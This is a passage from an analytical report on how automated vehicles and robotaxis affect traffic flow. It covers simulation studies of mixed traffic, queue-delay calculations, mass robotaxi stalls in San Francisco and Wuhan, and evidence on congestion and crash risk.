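At a steady 10 m/s, an all-automated lane carried less traffic than an all-human one. Some mixed lanes carried even less, because an automated vehicle leaves an especially long gap behind a human driver. Grouping the automated vehicles reduced this loss because fewer of them followed human drivers. At 20 and 30 m/s, flow rose as the share of automated vehicles increased.

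Lyu and colleagues then simulated the vehicles on a ring road, adding more until traffic jammed. With settings generated for the two higher speeds, a larger automated share raised the peak flow. Once the ring was congested, the all-automated lane carried the least traffic, whichever speed the settings came from. They attribute this to automated vehicles' longer headways at low speed. The standstill gap probably also contributes, since it makes up much of the space each car occupies in slow traffic. The fitted average gap was 4.9 metres for an automated vehicle behind another and 2.4 metres for a human driver behind another.

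A motorway full of these vehicles could therefore carry more traffic before a jam but less during one, when commuters most need the capacity.

### Small disturbances in long lines

Each follower in these simulations amplified disturbances only slightly, if at all. Even at 10 m/s, the peak gain was below about 1.07 for nine in ten of the sampled followers. But Lyu and colleagues simulated lines of 100 vehicles, where small gains multiply from one vehicle to the next.

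In simulated lines with many automated vehicles grouped together, the worst 5 per cent of runs at 10 m/s amplified a disturbance by a factor of at least 3.5 from front to back. The corresponding figure was about 1.4 at 20 m/s and below 1.05 at 30 m/s. Automated vehicles tend to amplify the same slow oscillations, so each vehicle in a group adds to the same disturbance, while human drivers among them partly interrupt this build-up. Dedicated lanes group automated vehicles on purpose, so they could increase the risk of such amplification.

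Lyu and colleagues recommend improving how automated vehicles respond to changes in the leader's speed. In the stability condition for cruise control, this corresponds to raising k₂ instead of T. Longer gaps would reduce capacity and might not remove the amplification.

A 3.5-fold amplification over 99 followers is about 1.3 per cent per vehicle. In the test by Gunter and colleagues with seven real cars, amplification was about 23 per cent per car, at a speed where Lyu and colleagues find little amplification. Differences in the vehicles, their settings and the size of the disturbance could explain part of the gap. The lead car in the test slowed sharply, while the calculation assumes small changes in speed.

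Another reason for caution is that the settings come from four-second segments of the recordings. The oscillations that grow at 10 m/s last about a minute or longer, and those at 20 and 30 m/s last roughly 10 and 26 minutes or more. Lyu and colleagues did check that the model could follow recorded cars for 40 seconds, with gap errors of about 1.7 to 2.5 metres, but they report only one example for each pairing. They observe that short experiments may miss slow disturbances, and short segments may miss them too.

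### Older fleets and different roads

Lyu and colleagues simulated a single lane with no merging, so they left out the events that start breakdowns in Kerner's simulations. Each vehicle also kept its initial settings throughout a run, so a car whose settings came from traffic at 30 m/s still used them after the road had jammed, even though behaviour changed with speed in the study's own data.

The papers that describe the main datasets date from 2020 and 2021. Robotaxi software has changed a lot since then, and OpenACC contains no robotaxis. "Automated" in this study therefore means a mix of early test vehicles and ordinary cars with cruise control.

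The effect of road type is harder to separate. Much of the high-speed data on automated vehicles comes from highways, and Lyu and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the automated vehicles' shorter headways at high speed. Road type also affects the human data. The fitted braking rate for humans following humans has two separate peaks, one from a highway dataset and the other from Lyft's data on urban and suburban streets. A fair test of the reversal would compare automated and human followers on the same roads at the same times.

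An average automated vehicle may also be a poor guide to how mixed traffic behaves. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted a car-following model to 40 human drivers on a ring road and to cars with ACC, which they call autonomous. Two vehicles of the same type could differ more than the average human driver and the average ACC car did. Some ACC cars had a fitted standstill gap of 15 to 20 metres, while most human drivers had one under 5 metres. A forecast could change considerably depending on which ACC car the analyst chose.

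### Forecasts for a city and a motorway merge

Sadid and Antoniou simulated a whole network in Munich, including junctions and traffic signals. Average travel time rose by about 10 per cent when 20 to 40 per cent of vehicles were automated, then fell as the share grew. With only automated vehicles, it was close to the level with only human drivers. The pattern was similar at peak demand and when demand was 30 per cent lower.

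They attribute the rise to friction between two styles of driving, and the small overall effect to signals and speed limits that constrain everyone. The second explanation is convincing for a city centre, where a car that saves half a second on its headway will often spend it waiting at the next red light. They also did not retime the signals to use any new capacity.

The first explanation is less secure. When automated vehicles made up 20 or 40 per cent of traffic, their time gap was 0.8 seconds, shorter than the human drivers' 1.0 second, so long time gaps didn't cause the delay. But they used a different equation from the human drivers, one that slows cars at random to represent imperfect driving. Their settings also changed with their share of traffic, so the curve mixes the effect of having more automated vehicles with the effect of having different ones.

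The US Department of Transportation's summary, *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025), reports the travel times accurately. Its headline is that conflicts (simulated near misses) fell by 25 per cent with full automation, but it leaves out the 68 per cent rise at peak demand with a 40 per cent share of automated vehicles.

*Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (2025) models ride-hailing companies that add automated vehicles to their fleets. Average travel time changed little with the penetration rate but was lowest at about 50 per cent. The model calculates an equilibrium between trips, fares and routes, whereas the Munich simulation follows individual cars. Both found a small average effect, but a half-automated city was the best case in the equilibrium model and close to the worst in the Munich simulation.

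In the master's thesis *Transitioning to autonomous driving* (Delft University of Technology), Poland (2024) simulated a two-lane motorway with an on-ramp, where vehicles could change lanes. The human drivers could become distracted or overloaded. Adding Level 1 and 2 cars, which kept longer headways, made congestion start earlier but reduced dangerously close following. Traffic then improved as the share of Level 3 vehicles grew. Poland based the settings for each level on the literature and practical considerations, so these results are also forecasts that depend on assumptions about the vehicles.

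The table sets the time gaps behind several forecasts side by side.

| Study | Human time gap | Automated time gap | Where the automated gap came from | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haris and Roncoli | 3.0 s | 0.9 s | Assumption | 2.4 times the capacity on a 30 km/h street, by the capacity formula |
| Kesting and colleagues | 1.5 s for cars | 1.05 s at bottlenecks | Proposed design | About 7% more capacity at a 20% share |
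| Kumar and colleagues | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | Target set in training | 7.5% more capacity at a 100% share |
| Sadid and Antoniou | 1.0 s | 0.8 to 1.0 s | Optimisation | Trips about 10% longer at 20–40%, little change at 100% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1.35 s behind a human | 1.99 s behind a human | Recordings | Less flow at 36 km/h, more at 72 and 108 km/h |

### What a simulation can establish

A simulator can repeat the same rush hour, so an analyst can change one thing at a time and trace the difference to it. The ring-road results indicate that if automated vehicles follow other vehicles as the recorded ones did, the same fleet can raise a lane's peak flow and lower its flow in a jam. A single capacity figure would not show the lower flow in a jam.

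Simulations can also rule out general claims. The results at 10 m/s count against the claim that automation always increases capacity, and those at 30 m/s count against the claim that it always causes jams. But a simulation can't predict how a city's traffic will change when a particular company arrives unless the analyst knows how that company's vehicles follow, yield and merge. Analysts don't have to guess this behavior when a benchmark runs the driving software itself inside the simulator.

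Until such data exist, the most useful forecasts would give a range. An analyst could simulate the same network with automated time gaps of 0.9, 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, and report all three results and the gap at which the benefit disappears. A company could then compare its vehicles' time gap with that threshold. The simulated human traffic should also reproduce a real traffic breakdown that the analyst did not use for calibration, since matching average travel times is a much easier test.

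Simulations are more reliable when they model a robotaxi that has stopped in a traffic lane. The analyst needs to know where it stopped, for how long and how much traffic was on the road, all of which can be recorded. The queue behind it consists mostly of human drivers, whose behaviour researchers have measured for decades.

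## Incidents in which robotaxis blocked traffic

In December 2025, large numbers of robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's streets during an evening power cut. More than a hundred later stopped on one evening in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and in July 2026 large numbers stopped in San Francisco again, on the evening of a fireworks show, after it ended. These incidents barely affect crash rates because most of the harm was delay.

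### Why a vehicle in doubt stops

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so engineers design them to stop when a sensor fails or the software can't establish that a move is safe. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and its software no longer has to predict what other people will do. For a single car this rule is sensible, because an unsafe move could kill a pedestrian, while an unnecessary stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes.

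When a robotaxi blocks traffic, the drivers and bus passengers behind it bear most of the delay, while the operator loses perhaps one fare. Stopping is also less safe in some places, such as the middle lane of an urban expressway, where every approaching driver has to notice the car in time and its passengers can't safely get out.

A car in a minimal risk condition can still be stopped in a live lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith therefore renews a four-year-old call for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith distinguishes cars that keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote help from cars that pause in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. Smith thinks a system that pauses this way arguably belongs at Level 3, presumably because it still needs a person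 to get it going again.

### The cost of one blocked lane

Suppose a road has two lanes that can each carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, and 3,000 vehicles an hour arrive. A robotaxi stops in one lane for 15 minutes. The other lane still carries 1,800 an hour, so the queue grows by 1,200 an hour and reaches 300 vehicles. Once the robotaxi leaves, the road can again carry 3,600 an hour, which is 600 more than arrive, so the queue takes another 30 minutes to clear.

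On a graph of queue length against time, the queue forms a triangle 300 vehicles high and 45 minutes wide. The triangle's area is the total delay: ½ × 300 vehicles × 0.75 hours, or about 112 vehicle-hours. The 2,250 drivers who arrive during those 45 minutes lose three minutes on average and six at most.

For a blockage of t hours, the same steps give

delay = t² × (q − r) × (c − r) / (2 × (c − q))

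where q is the arriving flow, c is the road's full capacity and r is the capacity that remains during the blockage. The formula applies when q is between r and c.

| Case | Longest queue | Time until the queue clears | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, 3,000 vehicles an hour arriving | 300 | 45 min | 112 vehicle-hours |
| Blockage of 2 minutes | 40 | 6 min | 2 vehicle-hours |
| Blockage of 30 minutes | 600 | 90 min | 450 vehicle-hours |
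| Only 2,400 vehicles an hour arriving | 150 | 22 min | 28 vehicle-hours |
| 3,300 vehicles an hour arriving | 375 | 90 min | 281 vehicle-hours |
| Queue leaves 10% below full capacity | 300 | 90 min | 225 vehicle-hours |

Delay grows with the square of the blockage's duration. Ten two-minute stops cause about 20 vehicle-hours of delay in total, while one 20-minute stop causes 200. A count of stops is therefore a poor measure of the harm to traffic unless it includes their durations. Demand matters nearly as much. At night, when fewer than 1,800 vehicles an hour arrive, the same stop causes no queue.

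The last row allows for the reduced flow out of a jam that Kesting and colleagues describe. Unlike in the example, some drivers on real streets take another route, which shortens the queue. But 300 cars queued in two lanes take up about a kilometre, enough to block several side streets and hold up drivers who did not need to pass the robotaxi.

### Why a fleet stops together

Cars with human drivers mostly break down independently of each other. Suppose 1,000 cars each spend 0.1 per cent of the day, about a minute and a half, stuck in a lane. On average, one of them is stuck at any given moment. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that ten or more are stuck at that moment is about one in nine million.

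Robotaxis from one company run the same software, so a situation that stops one is likely to stop the next. The head of San Francisco's firefighters' union, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), described lines of robotaxis in which the first car can't determine how to proceed and the rest "turn into paperweights". In pictures of the December power cut, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam requires moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the operator's system handles each car separately.

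Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars also shares about 70 remote operators, or about one for every 43 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing that March. It isn't clear how many operators work at the same time. Waymo declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles at the hearing, according to SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority.

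When requests reach a support desk faster than staff can answer them, a queue builds, as it does behind a blocked lane. If the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive, then after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the newest of them will wait 10 minutes. If that car is in a live lane, it blocks the lane for those 10 minutes. Smith adds that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make the delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

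An event outside the fleet often sets off the surge. A power cut or a large crowd affects every robotaxi in the area within the same hour. Shared software helps afterwards, because one update can correct every car.

### San Francisco's power cut, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

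Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published days after the power cut, explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, requests came in faster than staff could answer them. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, and the two documents together provide a timeline.

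| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to spend time moving it | SFMTA |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for remote confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number | Waymo |
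| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

The reports peaked after Waymo had suspended the service, probably because its cars were still on the streets. They had to park or drive back to depots, in many cases through the same dark junctions. Waymo's incident response manager told the hearing that the company also let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

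The fleet of 829 vehicles logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help, an average of nearly two per vehicle. Some accounts misreported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

Waymo cautions that the figure doesn't indicate its effect on traffic, because it includes cars held up by other drivers or by congestion from the power cut, and some stops that might not have needed remote help. The objection is fair, but Waymo hasn't published the durations and locations of the stops, which would allow a better estimate. The company first claimed that the number of stops was confidential when asked for it at a hearing in January. It disclosed the total three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such data in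 future.

San Francisco's figures come from emergency calls, calls to the city's information line and staff reports. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, immobilised Waymo cars blocked vehicles of Muni, the city's transit system, delaying one by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, including one call of 53 minutes, and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

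Waymo and the city disagree on some points. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars by hand, while the city documented at least four. Waymo describes the first hours as uneventful, but firefighters had to deal with one of its cars at 2:20 p.m. SFMTA acknowledges that its figures are incomplete because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork. It also acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut.

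Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, who thought the incident was an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. He said that Waymo couldn't cope with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He worried more about an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads that rescuers need.

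Waymo responds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the outage itself was the main cause of the gridlock. It has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of these requests. At the March hearing, its representatives apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication with the city. They wouldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges, or commit to having the cars' software directly receive the fire department's warnings to avoid an area.

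### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, began stopping on Wuhan's roads with no obvious outside cause. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 vehicles halted, and police blamed a "system malfunction", AP (2026) reported. It was the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China.

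Some of the robotaxis stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and some passengers were too frightened to get out. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. The stops therefore created some crash risk, much of it for human drivers approaching from behind on the expressway.

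That passenger's car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. The car could therefore still move, yet it had been waiting in a live lane, which is what Smith objects to.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once pointed to a broken connection between the cars and the company's central systems rather than a fault in the driving software. Carscoops, which puts the number of vehicles at about 200, cites an unnamed source who said Baidu's engineers sent the cars a command to stop and collect data. Nobody has confirmed either account. In both, a single central failure affected the whole fleet, and testing one car on a track would not have revealed it.

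The government suspended new robotaxi permits after the outage. By late July it had begun issuing them again, and neither the authorities nor Baidu had disclosed the cause of the outage, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, San Francisco held a fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the show. By the end, he wrote, they had got stuck in travel lanes, stopping traffic and trapping Muni shuttles.

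Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and that some cars had run out of power while idling, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Tow trucks had to remove some of them. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that witnesses saw cars stopped for up to 20 minutes and that clearing them took several hours.

This fits a feedback loop in which a traffic jam drains the robotaxis' batteries, the stalled cars lengthen the jam, and the robotaxis behind them run down too. The loop also makes the robotaxis' share of the delay very hard to estimate, because a crowd leaving a fireworks show causes a jam even without them. Waymo said it was reviewing the night's incidents. After the mayor's letter, a spokesperson said the company had served other large events without such trouble, including the football World Cup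 and the National Basketball Association's All-Star weekend.

### Emergency crews

Robotaxis that block traffic do the most harm when they delay an ambulance or a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by automated vehicles by August 2023, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some reports described stopped cars in the way of crews, and others described cars that drove into an active emergency scene or came too close to staff. Dealing with these cars takes firefighters away from the emergency. They usually try hand signals first, SFMTA explains, then speak to the company through the car, and finally take control of the car and move it.

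On 8 July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to autonomous vehicle companies about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. He cited vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones, according to Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026). NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter specified no penalties, according to Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026).

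The letter adds federal support to what city officials had been reporting for years. But Morrison uses "pattern" to mean a set of similar cases, and reports about the letter don't give the number of cases or miles driven, so the letter doesn't establish how often robotaxis get in the way of ambulances.

### Freeway driving in November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It acted after robotaxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

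Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another incident, in which a robotaxi tried to drive past a highway patrol car during a traffic break, but the officer managed to hold it back. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it. This opens a gap farther along the road where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash.

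Waymo paused its freeway service across the US on 18 November and announced a recall two days later, citing trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan reports that a software update addresses the recall, so the cars stayed in service on other roads. But at the end of the month, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two recalls and that one of them still had no fix.

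Hogan doubts the episode with the patrol car would have ended in a serious collision, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding things. The danger is that a car enters a stretch of road that workers believe is closed. The pause itself also hurts traffic, because trips that would have used a freeway now have to use local roads.

After the December power cut, Waymo had updated its software so that cars would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Nothing links that update to the freeway incidents, but they illustrate why it is hard to judge a fleet by how rarely it stops. A company could block fewer lanes by making its cars bolder, so a regulator needs to look at crashes as well as stops.

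### Empty driving

Robotaxis also add to traffic when they are on the road between passengers. A study covered in Streetsblog USA's *Robot Cars Archives* in June 2026 found that driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as ordinary taxis do, and that they don't reduce the total distance vehicles travel. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside, which is consistent with a good deal of empty driving, though crashes are not a representative sample of miles driven.

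The effect on traffic depends on what the robotaxi replaces. Suppose a robotaxi drives 1.5 miles empty to reach a passenger, then carries them three miles. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi with the same empty mileage, total driving doesn't change. If they would have driven their own car, the robotaxi adds 1.5 miles, less whatever they would have driven looking for parking. If they would have taken the bus, it adds all 4.5 miles. Streetsblog reports that Uber acknowledges in its documents that self-driving taxis enlarge its taxi business, which suggests that some robotaxi trips are new.

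None of this measures city traffic speeds. Isolating the robotaxis' effect on speed would require travel times from the same streets before and after they arrived, and from similar streets without them, because fuel prices, roadworks and the return of office workers also affect traffic speeds. The effect of a few hundred extra cars spread across a city might be too small to separate from these other factors.

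### No rate and no human baseline

Incident reports are good evidence that something can happen but poor evidence of how often, because they don't include the miles driven. The events of December 2025 showed that a fleet of Level 4 vehicles can stop all at once and that such stops can delay an ambulance. But the 42 incidents in San Francisco might be many or few for the miles that 829 vehicles drove that day, and the city doesn't have the mileage for that area.

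They also lack a comparison with human drivers. People run out of fuel, double-park, break down at junctions and block ambulances, and they surely did some of this during the power cut. But the city doesn't calculate a rate per mile for such incidents, and stalled private cars seldom make the news, whereas stalled robotaxis are easily linked to a company. SFMTA's comparison with the previous Saturday is the closest thing to a baseline, but it covers only robotaxis. It shows that they caused far more trouble in the power cut than on a normal day, which would probably be true of human drivers as well.

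Other biases lower the count. Staff who are busy with an emergency don't fill in forms, and SFMTA's transit controllers said that more vehicles had encountered stalled robotaxis than the agency's records show. The count also leaves out general complaints that didn't name a location.

Waymo's strongest reply is that it provides tens of thousands of trips a day in California, and a few bad evenings are a small part of that. This is a reasonable defence for ordinary delay. A fair test would compare the minutes of blocked lane per thousand miles for robotaxis and human-driven taxis on the same streets. The defence is weaker for emergencies, because a fleet that blocks roads on only two evenings a year does the most damage if the city most needs its roads clear on those evenings.

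Waymo reports its stops to the state but treats the detailed data as confidential. San Francisco has asked the commission to make the number, duration and location of stops public. With that data and a traffic count for each street, an analyst could apply the queue calculation to every stop and add up the vehicle-hours of delay.

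## Evidence linking traffic flow to crashes

Drivers may crash in the queue behind a blocked lane, and a total of vehicle-hours does not include those crashes. If uneven traffic causes crashes, an automated vehicle that disturbs the flow can contribute to injuries that never appear on its own record. Crashes also cause congestion, so a fleet that crashes less should save other people time. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from human-driven traffic.

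### Crash odds in stop-and-go traffic

Researchers have debated since the 1960s whether uneven speeds make roads more dangerous. Many early studies used yearly averages for whole states, which can't show what traffic was doing when a particular crash happened. *Impact of traffic oscillations on freeway crash occurrences* (Zheng, Ahn and Monsere, 2010) used speeds recorded every 20 seconds by detectors along 12 miles of Interstate 5 in Portland, Oregon.

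One study used a matched case-control design, a method from medicine. For each crash in the evening peak between 2004 and 2007, it compared traffic in the ten minutes beforehand with traffic in the same ten minutes, at the same place and in similar weather, on days when traffic was congested but nobody crashed. Of the initial 242 crashes, the study kept 82. It excluded crashes that couldn't be timed, occurred in free-flowing traffic, had bad detector data or involved alcohol or drugs. Of the 82, 71 were rear-end crashes.

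They measured stop-and-go driving by the standard deviation of speed over the ten minutes. This standard deviation averaged 5 mph, and each extra 1 mph raised the odds of a crash by about 8 per cent (odds ratio 1.084, with a typical 95 per cent interval of 1.003 to 1.171). They calculated that a crash was therefore 1.49 times as likely on an average day as on a day with no oscillation. The same calculation at the two ends of the interval gives 1.02 and 2.2 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

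Zheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with 20 different random sets of comparison days. The best model included speed variation in 18 runs and average occupancy, which reflects traffic density, in only 9. This suggests that speed variation matters more than density. But the 95 per cent interval for speed variation excluded "no effect" in only 10 of the 20 runs, and every run used the same 82 crashes.

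Two weaknesses could exaggerate the effect. The researchers didn't exclude roadworks or earlier incidents, which can both disturb traffic and distract drivers. They also had to infer the time of some crashes from a sudden change in speed at nearby detectors. If an inferred time was a little late, they would have counted the slowdown caused by the crash as a disturbance before it.

If the central estimate is correct, a fleet that damped traffic waves enough to cut the standard deviation of speed from 5 to 4 mph would reduce the odds of a crash in congestion by about 8 per cent for everyone on the road. Cruise control that amplified waves by the same amount would raise the odds by about as much. Comparing the fleet's own crashes with a human benchmark would reveal little of either change, because few of the affected crashes would involve the fleet.

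### Crashes behind an incident

The evidence on secondary crashes is closer to the case of a stalled robotaxi. *Incident Response Evaluation Phase 3* (Hallenbeck, Pham and Watkins, 2011), a study for Washington State's transport department, covers incidents on freeways around Seattle throughout 2006, including crashes, broken-down vehicles and debris.

Across 42 stretches of freeway, the crash rate when an incident had affected travel times was on average 2.97 times the rate without such an effect in the morning peak, and 2.66 times in the evening peak. Hallenbeck and colleagues summarise this more cautiously as a rough doubling. On 11 of the stretches, the morning rate rose by less than half or not at all, and eight of those had no regular morning congestion. The researchers suspect that incidents create queues where drivers don't expect them.

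They describe the comparison as a simple summary of the data and recommend further statistical work. Rain or unusually heavy traffic makes both a breakdown and a crash more likely, and a simple ratio does not separate their effects from that of the breakdown.

Even so, the ratio can be used for a rough estimate. In the earlier example, a robotaxi blocks one of two busy lanes for 15 minutes, which delays 2,250 drivers and creates a queue that grows to about a kilometre. If each of them drives that full kilometre, and the crash rate is an ordinary three per million miles, the expected number of crashes is 0.004. Tripling the rate adds 0.008, or about one extra crash for every 120 such blockages.

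Even if every secondary crash injured someone, it would take about 100,000 blockages of this kind, or one for every 2,700 miles driven, to offset the roughly 841 injury crashes that Waymo has avoided. Waymo's stops during the December 2025 power cut averaged about two minutes, so its ordinary driving is unlikely to come near that rate. Secondary crashes should be counted, but they probably don't outweigh the crashes avoided. The calculation doesn't cover crashes behind a robotaxi that brakes hard and drives on.

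### Whether slow traffic makes crashes milder

Congestion might cause more crashes but injure fewer people, because a crash is less severe when the vehicles' speeds differ less. If two cars of equal mass collide and stick together, each changes speed by half the difference between their speeds, and the energy the cars absorb rises with the square of that difference. Hitting a car that is 10 km/h slower does far less damage than hitting one that is 60 km/h slower.

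Zheng and colleagues review three studies with conflicting findings on how congestion affects crashes. Shefer suggested in 1997 that congestion makes crashes more frequent but less severe, though the model was tested on simulated data. Noland and Quddus concluded from London data in 2005 that urban congestion probably reduces neither the number of crashes nor their severity. Wang and colleagues agreed in 2009 after studying a motorway near London, but they measured congestion with hourly figures averaged over a year, which can't separate steady slow traffic from stop-and-go traffic.

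Crash severity probably also depends on where in a jam the crash happens. Closing speeds are low inside a slow queue, but at its tail, drivers arriving at full speed meet stopped cars. A robotaxi that halts on an expressway, as some did in Wuhan, creates a new tail, so the milder crashes inside queues are little reassurance about such stops.

### Delay that safer vehicles could save

The official US estimate is that incidents cause 25 per cent of congestion. FHWA's *Reducing Non-Recurring Congestion* counts anything from a flat tyre to an overturned lorry carrying hazardous material as an incident, so crashes account for only part of that share. FHWA's *Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation for Traffic Incident Management Applications* credits the estimate to a 2004 study, and FHWA describes its breakdown of congestion by source as a composite of two modelling exercises. The Bureau of Transportation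 Statistics' *Transportation Disruption and Disaster Statistics (TDADS)*, part of a project to replace the estimate, calls it outdated.

Later estimates depend heavily on the method used. In Atlanta, researchers for the National Academies linked incidents to roughly a third of congestion, but they counted an entire rush hour as incident-related if a single incident occurred during it, which they acknowledge overstates the share. Hallenbeck and colleagues attributed about 30 per cent of delay on Seattle's freeways to all incidents and 11 per cent to reported crashes alone. Their figures are conservative because they subtracted the time that drivers downstream saved when a blockage held traffic back.

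The lowest and most recent figure comes from *Wisconsin Highway Delay Causation Study* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared travel times in 15-minute intervals with the usual delay at each place and matched the excess to crashes, roadworks, weather and other events. Crashes accounted for less than 5 per cent of delay in 2024, against about 24 per cent for roadworks. The network studied includes roads with traffic lights, which accounted for much of the rest. Some crash delay was probably also counted as "unclassified", a category that can include queues that spread beyond the area searched for a cause.

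Suppose every vehicle had 80 per cent fewer crashes, close to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, and delay fell in proportion.

| Estimate | Share of all delay | Delay saved |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, crashes only | under 5% | under 4% |
| Hallenbeck and colleagues, crashes only | 11% | about 9% |
| FHWA, all incidents | 25% | 20%, if breakdowns and debris fell equally |

The last row overstates the savings, because avoiding collisions doesn't prevent flat tyres. The savings would also be much smaller while there are few automated vehicles. If they made up a tenth of traffic and crashed as often as other vehicles, they would be in about 19 per cent of two-vehicle crashes. On the Seattle figures, preventing four-fifths of those crashes would save about 1.7 per cent of delay.

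The delay a crash causes depends on how many lanes close, for how long and at what time of day. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction is in injury crashes, so it does not measure delay. A driverless car may take longer to move after a minor collision than one whose driver can pull over.

The Seattle report also provides data for checking the queue calculation for a stalled robotaxi. It reproduces earlier research in which blocking one of two lanes removed 68 per cent of a road's capacity, because traffic in the open lane slows down too. The queue calculation assumed a loss of 50 per cent. With the higher figure, the 15-minute blockage causes about 236 vehicle-hours of delay instead of 112. Hallenbeck and colleagues measured an average of 814 vehicle-minutes of delay per minute of lane closure, or about 204 vehicle-hours for 15 minutes.

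They found, however, that delay grew roughly in proportion to an incident's duration, whereas in the queue formula it grows with the square of the duration. Real drivers can leave the freeway when they see a long queue, which may explain some of the difference. Long blockages may therefore cause less delay than the formula suggests, though still far more than short ones.

### Drivers who run into automated vehicles

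If automated vehicles brake abruptly, the drivers directly behind them should be the first to suffer. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but mainly because other kinds of crash have nearly disappeared. The number of rear-end injury crashes is 48 per cent below the human benchmark, so the high share is weak evidence of such harm.

If a fleet never ran into anyone and other drivers hit it as often as they hit each other, its rate of involvement in rear-end crashes should be about half that of human drivers. Each two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so striking accounts for half of human involvement.

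Waymo's cars struck the other vehicle in two of the 15 rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. If the same split holds for the newer injury crashes, other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars roughly 0.9 times as often as they rear-end human-driven ones. Teoh and colleagues' direct estimate was lower, but its interval includes 0.9. Neither estimate shows the excess of these crashes that abrupt braking should produce.

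The injury figure could still miss one, because many robotaxis are empty when another car hits them. Traffic conditions could also push the rate the other way. Most of the Portland crashes in congestion were rear-end crashes, so a fleet that operates mainly in busy traffic will encounter more inattentive drivers, however gently it brakes.

The evidence gives little support to the idea that abrupt braking explains these crashes. It doesn't show what happens to the third or fourth car in the line.

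### Near misses in place of crashes

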